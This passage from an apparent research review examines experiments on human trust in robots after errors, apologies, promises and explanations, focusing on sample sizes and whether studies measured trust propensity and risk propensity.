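| Attitude as a moderator of the response | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

The errors clearly reduced trust. People whose robot stayed silent after its errors lost about one scale point more each time than a separate group whose robot made no errors. But the experiment doesn't show that any response helped on average. One reason may be that Esterwood and Robert counted every rise in trust as zero, so a response that left people more trusting than before the error looked no better than one that only prevented a loss.

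In Esterwood and Robert's experiment, trust propensity predicted how much trust people lost after every error by the robot, and accounted for 7% to 11% of the variation that the other predictors left unexplained. The test doesn't show whether trusting people lost more trust or less. They may have lost more because they had more to lose, or less because they gave the robot the benefit of the doubt. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, had found no sign that trust propensity affects how trust changes.

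Attitude mattered only after the second error. Promises were then the most effective response for limiting the loss of trust among people who liked the idea of working with robots, and may have been the least effective among those who didn't. With three errors to test, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time. However, the role of attitude differed between errors in a separate test (*p* = 0.02), which makes chance a less likely explanation. Esterwood and Robert suggest that people are still working out how much to trust the robot at the first error and have made up their minds by the second, but the two researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. It is also odd that promises worked best just after the robot had broken its first one. A larger experiment is needed to confirm the finding.

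### An error or a deliberate choice?

Robots can also damage trust by making decisions that people dislike. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students followed a virtual partner through two simulated military missions. In each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, and the partner later explained why. In one, it said a sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

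All the students heard both explanations, and about half heard each one first. In both missions, 22 students had a human soldier as their partner and the other 22 had a four-legged robot. Kox and colleagues asked only about demographics beforehand and don't report measuring trust propensity or risk propensity.

This is a minor problem for the comparison between the two explanations, which Kox and colleagues made within subjects. The table shows average ratings of the partner, on a scale from 1 to 5, just before and after the explanation.

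| Rating | Error: before, after | Choice: before, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | 2.4, 3.0 | 2.4, 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.1, 3.8 | 3.2, 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0, 3.8 | 3.1, 3.2 |

All three ratings recovered after the partner admitted an error. When it instead described a deliberate choice, students rated its ability somewhat higher but its benevolence even lower than before. A stable trait can't explain this contrast, though it could affect how strongly each student reacted. Without trait scores, nobody can check whether trusting students were more forgiving.

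The contrast between an error and a choice is also blurred because the partner that blamed its sensor admitted, "I failed to advise you correctly," which Kox and colleagues think may have worked as an apology. The students had to stay close to their partner throughout, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance.

The same students did both missions, and they trusted the partner less in the second, whichever explanation came first. Their average rating for a mission fell by about 0.25 points, more than the overall difference of 0.15 between the two explanations. About half the students heard each explanation first, so the drop doesn't favour either one.

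Unmeasured traits could more easily distort the comparison between human and robot partners, because different students had each type of partner. Kox and colleagues found no difference in trust between the partners (*p* = 0.88), but with 22 people per group, a chance gap in trust propensity could have hidden lower trust in robots. Even with perfectly matched groups, an experiment of this size could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the result rules out a very large difference between partners but not a moderate one.

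### Other comparisons of humans and robots

In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) did find differences between trust in a person and trust in a robot. Participants built block structures with either a person or a human-like robot. Their partner made a mistake, then apologised, explained it and promised to do better. At first, participants trusted the robot less than the person. After the mistake, trust in the person fell more sharply and didn't fully recover, while trust in the robot returned to its starting level.

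A chance difference in trust propensity between the groups could produce or exaggerate the difference in initial trust. The difference in how far trust fell is less affected, because it is measured from each person's own earlier rating. But trust that starts higher can also fall further, so the higher starting point may explain part of the sharper fall.

*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 82 people, also benefited from measuring trust repeatedly. A robot left the planned route during a virtual mission and either explained why or didn't. Trust fell when the robot gave no explanation and stayed stable when it did. A group that simply contained more trusting people would have given higher ratings throughout, so such a difference between the groups wouldn't by itself explain why trust fell in only one condition.

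Splitting a small sample into many groups makes chance differences between them much larger. *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) used the same lending game as Gibson and colleagues. Each of the 44 participants had a human or robot partner that let them down in one of three ways: it performed poorly, collected rewards that only it could keep, or returned less than it had promised. The partner returned the same amount of money in all three cases, which is a good way to separate the reason for a loss from its size. But the six groups had only about seven people each. With random assignment, two groups that small will differ by more than half a standard deviation in trust propensity about one time in three.

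Participants lent more to the robot than to the human over time. Alarcon and colleagues call such lending "risk-taking", but it doesn't measure the participants' risk propensity, so it can't serve as a covariate.

Small samples also make it hard to learn about the traits themselves. Thomsen (2022), in *NoRobot's perfect*, explored whether trust propensity, forgiveness and perceived threat influenced trust in an agent that gave wrong safety advice during a virtual house search. None of the three had a significant effect, but with 38 participants, a simple test would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.3 more than half the time.

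### Which traits do experimenters measure?

The four experiments with the most detailed information on traits treated them as follows.

| Experiment | Agent behaviour | Trust propensity | Risk propensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Type of explanation | Measured before, tested in the model, left out | Not measured |
| Bouman | Working or failing robot | Measured before, compared between groups | Not measured |
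| Esterwood and Robert | Response to errors | Measured before, adjusted for | Not measured |
| Kox and colleagues (error or choice) | Explanation and type of partner | No measure reported | No measure reported |

Other researchers did consider risk attitudes. Gummerum and colleagues measured them in their balloon experiment, though only after the robot had commented on people's play, and Morana and others controlled for them in a study of an investment chatbot. Chung and Yang measured both traits, as did Hass, but they were mainly studying how people differ, not how a change in the machine's behaviour affects trust. Experimenters may tend to measure the trait closest to their topic, such as trust propensity in studies of trust and risk attitudes in studies of gambling or investment. These examples are too few to show how common it is to control for both.

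Leaving out risk propensity probably matters most when the agent's behaviour changes the risk of relying on it. Bouman didn't ask about perceived risk, on the grounds that only the robot's failures differed between the groups. But those failures made carrying a box together risky. Players could move a medium-sized box quickly with the robot and perhaps lose it, or carry it safely alone at a thirtieth of the normal speed. Cautious players may have given up on the robot sooner than daring ones. If one group happened to have more cautious people, that could have changed the difference in how often the two groups worked with the robot, but it could hardly explain a 2.70-point fall in trust.
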